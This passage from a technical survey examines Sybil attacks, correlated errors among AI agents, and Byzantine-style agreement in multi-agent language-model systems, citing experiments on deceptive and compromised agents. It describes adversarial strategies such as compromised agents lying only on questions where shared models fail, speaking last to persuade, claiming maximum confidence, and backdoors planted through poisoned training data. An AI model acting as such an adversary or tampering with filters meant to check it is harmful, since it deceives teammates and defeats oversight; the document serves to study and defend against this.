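A more direct defence is to weight votes by something an attacker cannot multiply by opening accounts, such as money. If votes are proportional to deposits, 100 dollars in one account have the same influence as one dollar in each of 100 accounts, so splitting gains nothing. This works only if influence is exactly proportional to money. Some voting schemes use the square root of the deposit to limit the influence of wealthy voters, but then 100 dollars give 10 votes in one account and 100 votes when split evenly across 100 accounts.

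Another option is to require computing work, which Bitcoin uses to choose who adds the next block of transactions. Douceur's objection that a powerful machine can pass for several weak ones does not apply, because Bitcoin does not count machines. It requires only that honest participants control most of the computing power and keep paying to run it.

Both methods bound the adversarial share rather than the number of accounts, but they do not restore independent opinions. If one honest investor holds 40% of the deposits, the result depends heavily on that person's mistakes. Wealth is often concentrated. Nasrulin and colleagues cite a news report of a MakerDAO decision in which one large holder had 94% of the voting power.

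Verifying people gets closer to the head count that the guarantees assume, but someone has to do the verifying. Another approach is to let people run any number of accounts, provided each has an accountable owner. The collector can then count all of an owner's accounts as one source, or hold the owner liable for the harm those accounts cause.

Credit networks apply this idea to recommendations. As Seuken and Parkes explain, a member who vouches for someone promises to cover that person's debts. Mallory gains nothing by vouching for a Sybil, because she has to cover whatever it consumes. But these networks need people who already trust one another enough to take that risk.

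| What the collector counts | How an attacker gains influence | Cost to privacy | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buys or borrows a larger share | Low, if accounts can be anonymous | People with little money have little say |
| Computing work | Buys or rents more hardware | Low | Participants have to keep paying for hardware and electricity |
| Verified persons | Forges, buys or borrows credentials | The issuer learns who each applicant is | Excludes people who lack the required documents or refuse the checks |
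| Accountable owners | Sets up shell companies or recruits front men | Someone can trace each account to its owner | Excludes anonymous participants |

Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that every reputation system faces this kind of trade-off and can have at most two of three properties: it works for any kind of contribution, it needs no trusted party, and it fully resists Sybils. For example, a network can use cryptography to check that a member has stored a file without relying on a trusted party, but no such proof can show that someone wrote a useful comment. They base the conjecture on existing designs and do not offer a proof.

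### Identities for AI agents

AI agents make Sybil attacks easier, because one person can run thousands of agents that write different messages and maintain separate histories. Tests meant to show that a user is human also become less useful as software gets better at passing them.

An early example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The security company Wiz gained access to its database and found about 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner. Wiz also reported that nothing stopped a person from registering agents in bulk, or from posting as an agent without using any AI. Many owners may have had harmless reasons for running several agents, but a vote among the agents would have been a poor measure of how many independent parties agreed.

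Registries for AI agents face the same problem. ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025, describes how to list agents on the Ethereum blockchain, with one registry for identities and another for client feedback. The standard warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. Anyone who requests a summary of an agent's ratings must name the reviewers whose ratings should count. This gives each user a trusted starting point, as Cheng and Friedman's theorem would suggest, but users still have to find reviewers they can trust.

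Other proposals tie agents to their owners. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends the standards that websites already use for logins, so that an agent can carry a credential showing whom it acts for and what that person has authorised. A collector who receives 12 reports from one owner's agents could then count them as one. This depends on owners' identities being hard to duplicate, because otherwise an attacker with 12 email addresses might pass as 12 owners.

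Personhood credentials are meant to show that an account belongs to a distinct real person without revealing who that person is. In the 2024 proposal by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, an issuer such as a government checks that each applicant is a real person and gives out at most one credential per person. The holder can then prove cryptographically to a website that they have a credential, using a different pseudonym for each site. The site can limit each credential to one account, but neither the site nor the issuer can follow the person from one site to another.

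The limit is looser if a site accepts several issuers, because one person might hold a credential from each. People can also sell or lend their credentials, or let an AI agent use them, so a credential does not prove that a human wrote a message. An attacker would still need to recruit a new person for each additional set of credentials, which costs far more than opening an account.

Agents with different honest owners may run on copies of the same model and make the same errors, so even a perfect count of owners would not show how many independent judgements the collector has.

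## Whether AI agents fail independently

Suppose nine AI agents each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time, and with 99 agents it is right more than 99.99% of the time. Under the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, adding voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards certainty if all voters err independently and are more likely to be right than wrong. Kohli (2026) notes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the same reasoning underlies the common practice of having panels of language models vote.

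When agents' errors are positively correlated, each extra agent improves the average less. Suppose n reports each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², so their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports would have the same variance, so this is the effective number of agents. At ρ = 0.5, nine agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and ninety are equivalent to 1.98. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example, however many agents are added.

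The collector can't detect this loss from the reports alone, because a shared error doesn't change the differences between them.

### How shared mistakes use up the margin

A majority vote of nine agents can withstand four wrong votes, whoever casts them. If two of the agents are compromised, meaning that an opponent controls what they report, the vote can withstand only two mistakes by the honest agents.

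Suppose each of the seven honest agents is right 90% of the time, and the two compromised agents always vote for the wrong answer. If the honest agents err independently, the vote goes wrong on 2.6% of questions. Now suppose three of the honest agents run on the same model and always make the same mistakes. Whenever that model is wrong, its three votes and the two compromised votes make a majority of five, so the vote goes wrong four times as often as it would if the honest agents erred independently.

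| Honest agents' errors | Vote wrong, seven honest agents only | Vote wrong, with two compromised agents added |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Three agents always err together | 3.4% | 10.3% |

When only the shared model gets a question wrong, its three agents and the two compromised agents outvote the other four. The compromised agents succeed only because those three honest agents err together, since the right answer would have won 6 to 3 if just one of them had made the mistake. Yet the average correlation among the seven honest agents is just 0.14, because only 3 of their 21 pairs share errors.

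An opponent could exploit correlated failures. If the honest agents use publicly available models, the opponent can run those models in advance and look for questions on which they fail together. The compromised agents can then lie on those questions and answer all the others honestly.

Adding agents does not necessarily restore the margin. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models each agent's judgement as a hidden score that is partly common to all the agents. If the scores have correlation ρ and each agent is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is 14%, compared with 20% for a single agent.

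If two ninths of the agents are compromised and always vote for the wrong answer, the error rate that a committee approaches as it grows rises to about 22% in the same model, so even a very large committee does worse than one honest agent, which is wrong 20% of the time. If the honest agents' errors were independent, their 80% accuracy would be well above the 64% needed for a correct majority, and the committee's error rate would fall toward zero as it grew.

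### A precedent in software

Engineers faced the same question long before language models, when they hoped to mask bugs by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence decision, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test inputs.

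Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Programmers who had not worked together had sometimes made the same logical mistake, and some inputs exposed different mistakes in several programs. Voting could still have helped, because most inputs that caused any failure caused only one program to fail.

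### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

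Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives to each answer.

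A majority vote among many models can fail when they choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. If the models' errors had been independent, with the same accuracies, the vote would have scored about 0.98.

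At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues interpret this to mean that the group knew the answer but could not recover it by voting. But the figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared failures were caused by the questions themselves. Two of the ten hardest asked about a resolution that the models had not been shown, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data.

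Kohli measured the effective number of voters in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence related to another in 1,000 pairs, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a collector should be wary of treating unanimity as proof.

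No method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 language models from 21 developers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of language models predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

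Correlations between pairs of agents do not determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. A low average correlation therefore does not rule out questions on which the whole group fails.

### Why the measurements differ

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. This may be quite close to Kohli's 0.39, because the two figures measure different things. Kohli's is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between errors coded as 0 or 1, while Li and Hai's is the tetrachoric correlation, which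 applies to the hidden scores assumed to lie behind those errors. If two agents are each wrong half the time, a correlation of 0.6 between their hidden scores produces a correlation of 0.41 between their errors.

The formula for effective voters requires the ordinary correlation, while the formula for the limit on a large committee requires the hidden one. Confusing the two can cause large errors. In Chen's mathematics data, the ordinary correlation is 0.53 and the hidden one is 0.78. An early version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used the ordinary correlation instead of the hidden one, which made joint failures look 32 times as common as predicted. The corrected ratio is about 2.5.

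The rates at which models share a wrong answer measure how concentrated wrong votes are on one option, not how often models are wrong together. Manrique and colleagues' 87% also appears to describe whole groups of failing models, while Kim and colleagues count pairs. If three of four failing models choose the same option, that option has 75% of the group's votes, but only half of the pairs agree.

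The format of the questions also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two forms. With multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. Multiple choice can hide questions that no model can answer, because at least one model is likely to guess correctly.

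The largest dispute is over question difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues used. After they accounted for differences in difficulty, most of the correlation on HELM disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some correlation remained and seemed to follow the models' developers and families.

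Kohli also allowed for difficulty, but found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, whereas Jo and colleagues estimated it from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the latter method may simply classify the questions it affects as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which appear almost uncorrelated until other companies' models are added for comparison.

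Agents may fail together because a question is hard or because they learned the same mistake. The cause doesn't change the outcome of a vote, but it matters for choosing a remedy, since replacing one model with another won't help if the question is hard for all of them.

Voting is sometimes worthwhile even when the effective number of voters is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts counted as only 2.6 voters, yet the panel beat every individual judge, which Kohli's panel did not. The result depends largely on how much better the best member is than the rest. When Chen had groups of three models of unequal quality vote on hard questions, the groups scored an average of ten percentage points below their best member.

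*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most extreme estimate, based on daily calls on large US stocks by models from three developers. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. However, more than 95% of their joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy, and models that give the same answer are right or wrong together. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the models' shared tendency to recommend buying, and may not carry over to questions on which their answers vary.

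### One cause, several compromised agents

Besides making the same mistakes, agents can be compromised by the same attack. An opponent who plants a backdoor in a base model may gain control of every agent built on it. An opponent who takes over a search tool can show the same false page to every agent that uses it, and one who steals a supplier's password may get into all the systems the supplier runs. Castro and Liskov gave a similar warning about PBFT's replicas.

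Suppose each model that a team relies on has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, and that a compromised model compromises every agent running on it. The table shows the risk for a team of nine agents.

| How the team is built | More than two agents compromised | Five or more compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nine different models | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| Three models, three agents on each | 14.3% | 0.7% |
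| One model | 5% | 5% |

Using three models is the worst choice for a protocol that tolerates two bad members, because compromising any one model breaks it. When a trusted collector counts a majority vote, three models are much safer than one, because the opponent must compromise two of them to control five votes.

The bound f should therefore count independent causes of compromise rather than copies of an agent. By the 3f + 1 rule, nine agents can reach agreement without signatures despite two traitors. But if the nine agents run on three models, there are only three independent causes of compromise, and the group would need at least four models to tolerate one compromised model.

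Causes of failure can also overlap. Nine agents might use nine different models while five of them share a search tool. The designer then has to list the group of agents that each cause would affect. In *Efficient Byzantine Agreement Secure Against General Adversaries* (1998), Matthias Fitzi and Ueli Maurer showed that participants can still reach agreement without signatures when an opponent can take over any one group on such a list, as long as no three of the groups together include everyone.

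Company names do not reliably show whether models share a cause of error. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Agreement this close is a reason to look for a common origin. Low correlation, however, does not show that agents are independent under attack. Two models with unrelated mistakes may run on the same cloud service, and an opponent who takes over that service can control both.

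The same poisoned training data could also affect models from different companies. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor with only about 250 documents, so developers who collect text from the same websites might end up with the same backdoor in their models. The experiments did not test this possibility.

### Whether diversity lowers the correlation

Using different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. When Li and Hai sampled the same model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote among three samples barely improved the result. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 among repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 among answers from different models of similar accuracy. With three answers per group, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On easier mathematics questions, the advantage was smaller and could have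 been due to chance.

The benefit of choosing models from different developers is less certain. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of voters from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. After adjusting for the models' ability, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on the correlation for items that should be rejected.

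Even a real drop in the correlation between two models' errors may prevent few shared errors. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and these errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). When both error rates are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If achieving that lower correlation means replacing one model with another whose error rate is 25%, the share falls only to 9.5%.

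*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 models from five families, using a simple classifier to infer each model's view of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation again fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A collector who can measure error rates should therefore consider them as well as who made the models.

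Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, but the effective number of voters among the nine judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Each change applied to all nine judges at once, so these tests do not show what would happen if the judges used different methods. *SynthAVE* did mix prompts, and found that a new prompt added little compared with a new model family.

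Another approach is to accept that the agents' errors are correlated and weigh their arguments instead of counting votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare the agents' arguments where their reasoning diverged. This beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average in tests with small models. The method can select a correct answer that only a minority of agents gave, but it cannot help when every agent makes the same mistake, because there is nothing to compare.

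Adding people might bring in more independent judgement. On Kohli's three sets of sentence tasks, ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the nine models. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it could miss errors that particular people share.

Giving agents different evidence is a promising remedy, but none of these studies measured whether it lowers the correlation. It might help with questions like the Colombian ones, where an agent with access to the missing resolution could have answered questions that uninformed models could not settle by voting. The agents would need separate routes to the evidence, however, because an opponent who controls a single shared database can mislead them all.

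## Whether honest AI agents follow the rule and stay honest

Protocols for reaching agreement without a collector need honest members to follow the rule exactly and to stay honest whatever they hear. Recent experiments have tested whether AI agents do either.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on agreeing on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of these starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a reason, sees the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent gains more from one number than from another.

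Even with no adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement, although the whole group would have agreed in the second round if every agent had adopted the lowest number proposed in the first. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models, and the larger one succeeded in 67.4% of games, compared with 15.8% for the smaller. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of 16.

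Warning agents that adversaries might be present made agreement harder, even though none were. Groups running on the larger model succeeded in 75.4% of games when told that everyone was honest. With the warning, they succeeded in 59.1% and took about twice as long.

The researchers then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest agents. The adversaries could not send different messages to different agents, which made them weaker than Lamport's traitors. Valid agreement still became rarer, and in some configurations all 25 games ran out of time. The honest agents seldom stopped on an invalid result, so the adversaries mostly caused stalemates. A stalemate is better than an invalid result if the team can hand the question to a person, but not if it has to act at once.

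Some of the stalling may come from the design of the game. With eight honest agents and four adversaries, stopping takes eight votes, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. At one point, the instructions also told honest agents that all agents had to propose the same number to win, which any adversary can prevent forever.

More importantly, the instructions told each honest agent to look at what most others were proposing and to help the group converge, but gave no exact procedure. The experiment therefore shows that these models are poor at improvising a protocol. It did not test how well they would follow an explicit one.

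### A filter run by ordinary code

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared agents given only a prompt with agents also helped by a classical algorithm. The 15 honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. They exchanged only numbers, and each saw only the previous round's proposals. The prompt told them to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. Some adversaries tried to pull the honest agents' numbers up, and others tried to pull them down.

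By the 3f + 1 rule, a suitable algorithm can guarantee agreement among 15 honest members when there are up to seven adversaries. With only the prompt to guide them, the agents often failed to agree when there were two adversaries. Anand and Pappas then used ordinary code to discard the f highest and f lowest proposals and show each honest agent only the rest. The table shows how often all the honest agents ended with the same number, in ten trials per setting. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

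| Temperature | No adversaries, prompt only | Two adversaries, prompt only | Two adversaries, with filter | Four adversaries, prompt only | Four adversaries, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten trials are too few to draw firm conclusions from the differences between temperatures, but the filter's advantage is clear. Without the filter, the agents never agreed when there were six adversaries, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

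The filter also worked when the collector overestimated f. When the code discarded six proposals at each end, the agents agreed in every trial with zero, two or four adversaries. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively. The filter helped even with no adversaries, probably because discarding 12 proposals leaves only two or three near the middle, so the agents have little left to disagree about.

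The adversaries were easy to filter out. They had not been told about the filter, and they pushed towards the ends of the range, which are the values it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that an adversary who stays within the honest range could evade it. The filter kept working even with more than seven adversaries. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns the worst possible adversary. These adversaries were weaker because they sent the same number to everyone.

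After the filter had run, each agent's language model still chose the next number. The proof that discarding and averaging leads to agreement therefore does not apply, because it requires a fixed formula for the averaging too. If code also did the averaging, the proof would apply, and the model would only supply the first number.

### Stronger models

More capable models are much better at agreeing when no adversary is present. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on either 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 69% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in these small groups, but almost never with 100 agents. The task is easy, since a group that always answered 0 would succeed every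 time.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) set a harder task, in which 36 agents in a network chose between red and blue. Half the agents earned slightly more if everyone chose red, the other half if everyone chose blue, and nobody earned anything without unanimity. Across six openly available models, the agents agreed in only 7.6% of 2,160 games. With OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol, they agreed in 129 of 180, or 71%, within the 18% to 95% range that people achieved in similar experiments.

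Most of the stronger model's failures came from one kind of network, with nine tight groups of four and few links between them. When agents in this network could see their neighbours' choices but could not send messages, they never agreed. In the other conditions, the model succeeded in 129 of 150 games. The failure to agree resembles that of the two groups of ten whose members discard outside opinions and so never converge. A better model does not make up for a network in which most agents hear mainly from their own group.

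ChatGPT 5.6-sol did better partly because it gave up its preferred colour more readily when most of its neighbours had chosen the other one. This helps a group of honest agents, but an adversary would exploit the same readiness to follow others.

### When a message changes the listener

A language model that reads a lie may repeat it as its own. It may also obey an instruction in a message, in which case it starts working for the opponent and may pass the instruction on. Either way, the number of bad reports can exceed f even though the opponent started with only f agents.

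Suppose seven honest agents all start with the right answer, and two adversaries argue for the same wrong one. An immediate vote would favor the right answer 7 to 2. If the agents discuss first, and each honest agent independently has a 20% chance of being persuaded, the wrong answer wins if three or more of them switch, which happens 15% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the wrong answer wins 35% of the time.

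Estimates of quantities are vulnerable in the same way. In the nine-source example, suppose the two liars report 1,000 and persuade the honest source that would have reported 103 to do the same. A trimmed mean that discards the two highest and two lowest reports still keeps one report of 1,000, and its output rises from 101 to 280.

Experiments on single models show that such switching is common. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), models first answered alone and then learned that several peers unanimously preferred a different answer. Models that abandoned a correct answer mostly switched to the peers' answer, so the pressure did more than make them unsure. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four models on seven sets of questions. Agreement among peers misled models that had been right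 much more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong.

Models are also influenced by who their peers claim to be. Qu and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose an answer, whether or not it was correct, when the peers endorsing it were labeled as authorities. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) likewise found that a peer's social identity affects how far a model conforms. An adversary that can choose its own description could exploit both effects.

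*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one adversary in debates among three agents. The agents answered hard mathematics problems, read one another's responses and revised their answers over several rounds. The adversary argued confidently for a plausible wrong answer. The researchers counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on problems that every honest agent had solved at the start.

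With three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 13.6% of those problems, so debate was already causing correct answers to be lost before any adversary joined. Turning one copy into an adversary raised the figure to 30.8%. Replacing one of the two remaining honest copies with an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 6.1%. Part of that improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b itself being harder to mislead, because its own answers count in the figure.

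The effect varies widely between models and subjects. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an adversary raised the figure only from 8.7% to 9.1% for mathematics, but from 0.4% to 7.3% for science questions.

An agent can also mislead others without meaning to. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some members of three-agent teams a false passage about the question, while every agent followed the same debate instructions. The misinformed agents did harm because they disagreed with others more often, which gave them more chances to change another agent's mind. In any one disagreement, an agent was no more likely to switch when disagreeing with a misinformed agent than with an uninformed one.

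Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). An adversary who can choose when to speak would therefore go last, like the rushing adversary in distributed computing.

### One deceptive member in a mixture of models

In a mixture of models, several language models draft answers, a second layer of models reads the drafts and writes improved versions, and a final model combines these into one answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a mixture with three models in each of the first two layers. On a set of general questions, the mixture's answers beat those of a reference model 49.2% of the time, after correction for length. With one deceptive model in the second layer, the figure fell to 37.9%, about what the final model achieves alone.

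The damage was greater on a reading test in which the final model could not see the text and each of the others saw only part of it. One deceptive model cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The lie caused most of this drop, not missing information, because removing the deceptive model and its part of the text raised accuracy by 45 percentage points. A similar attack on a mixture with a different final model reduced accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8% when all the models in the first two layers could read the whole text.

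Lies also passed through honest models. Wolf and colleagues put three deceptive models in the first layer and three honest ones in the second. The honest models had both the text and the correct answer, yet the mixture's accuracy fell to 23%. When the layers were swapped, so that the deceptive models read honest drafts before writing their own, accuracy was 64%. The honest drafts seem to have made the deceptive models less effective. When the deceptive models were not shown those drafts, they did more harm in the second layer, closer to the final decision, than in the first.

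### How the team is connected

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three ways of organising a team, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With one faulty agent, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where some agents report to a leader, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other. It fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. Huang and colleagues suggest that leaders helped because they saw several agents' versions of the same answer. However, the study tested only two systems with each structure, and the faulty agent's job differed between systems.

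Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied accidents rather than faulty agents by making messages disappear, arrive late or lose part of their content. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams each completed about 3%. Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from cases where the fault was in the last step, when evidence passes to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. If that message went missing, flat teams often had another route to the same evidence.

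Although these rankings conflict, their explanations agree that a team copes better when the agent that decides has more than one route to the evidence, whatever the team's structure. Zhou and colleagues found that switching to a flat team rescued between 19% and 27% of failed runs, while switching to another language model rescued less than 5%. Extra routes don't help if the same fault affects all of them. They also create a risk that isn't visible when faults are accidental, because an agent with access to the whole team can try to persuade every member.

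### Collecting answers before any discussion

The simplest defence against persuasion is to record each agent's answer before it hears from the others, then aggregate those answers. Becker and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote among three separate answers, with the same number of misinformed agents in each. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. Debate also processed roughly ten times as much text.

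An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much accuracy honest agents can lose through discussion. Four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol each solved every problem in a set from a mathematics competition, while three adversaries gave wrong answers. A vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by 4 to 3. After six rounds of discussion under a rule that relied on each agent's stated confidence, the honest agents were right only 10% of the time. Under Lee and colleagues' own method, in which each agent scores the messages it receives, they were right 93% of the time, which is still less often than a vote without discussion would have been.

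Discussion helps more when most agents start out wrong. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, debate beat the separate vote by up to 24 percentage points when at least two of the three agents were misinformed. Nilayam and colleagues found that replacing one of three Llama agents with an honest agent from another family raised the honest agents' final accuracy on mathematics from 42% to 71%. When the replacement was an adversary, their accuracy fell to 22%.

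A designer who relies on a bound below one half already assumes that bad reports are in the minority, which is the case where voting before discussion works best. The team can still discuss afterwards, and the recorded answers then show who changed their mind. Some work can't start with separate answers, though, because one agent depends on another, as when an agent that tests a program has to wait for the one that writes it.

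### Limiting what messages can carry

When agents must communicate, they can exchange fixed fields, such as a number or a choice from a list, instead of free text. A whole number between 0 and 50 can't contain an instruction or a persuasive argument. This should make it harder for one agent to take over another, although none of these experiments compared the same team with and without free text.

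Adversaries can still lie when messages are limited to fixed fields. Anand and Pappas' adversaries prevented agreement by sending only numbers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the adversaries misled the agents by always stating the maximum confidence, which is also a number. A safe format should leave out anything that lets a sender decide how much weight its own report gets.

When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message's content, 76% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning, because the message still looked valid. Fixed fields make missing information easier to notice, because code can check that every required field is present. However, a strict format also prevents agents from sending an unexpected fact or argument that would have corrected a shared mistake.

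### Keeping the rule outside the models

Wolf and colleagues' defences allow a direct comparison between a rule that code enforces and one left to a model's judgement. On the reading test with one deceptive model, their software sorted the second layer's answers into two groups by similarity of meaning. When the software discarded the smaller group, accuracy recovered from 44% to 82%. When it instead passed on all the answers, labelled by group, accuracy reached only 55%, although the final model had the information it needed to discard the smaller group itself.

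Asking another model to check the discussion has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote, and it never raised accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers. Huang and colleagues had more success with an inspector that corrected messages in transit, combined with instructions for agents to challenge one another. The combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems they tested.

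Warnings in the prompt can help too. In Becker and colleagues' tests, one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points under voting when every agent was misinformed, and did not significantly reduce it when the information was true. But in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, a warning about possible adversaries made agreement less likely, and the study of conformity found that making models resist wrong peers also tends to make them less likely to accept correction from right ones. Code that counts votes or discards extreme numbers avoids this trade-off because nothing in a message can change the rule it applies.

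Many agents can edit files and run commands, so an agent under an opponent's control might change a filter that runs on the same machine. The filter and the record of first answers should therefore be kept where no agent on the team can alter them.

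## Combining the answers and scores of AI agents

Medians, trimmed means and votes need reports that a collector can sort or count, but paragraphs of text have no obvious median. To find one, the collector can ask other models to score the texts, measure how similar the texts are, or let the agents judge each other's answers. Each approach measures a proxy for correctness, and an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and correctness.

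### Scores from a panel of judges

Developers often ask several language models to grade an answer and then average the grades. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes replacing the average with the geometric median. Each judge reports a short list of numbers, such as scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports.

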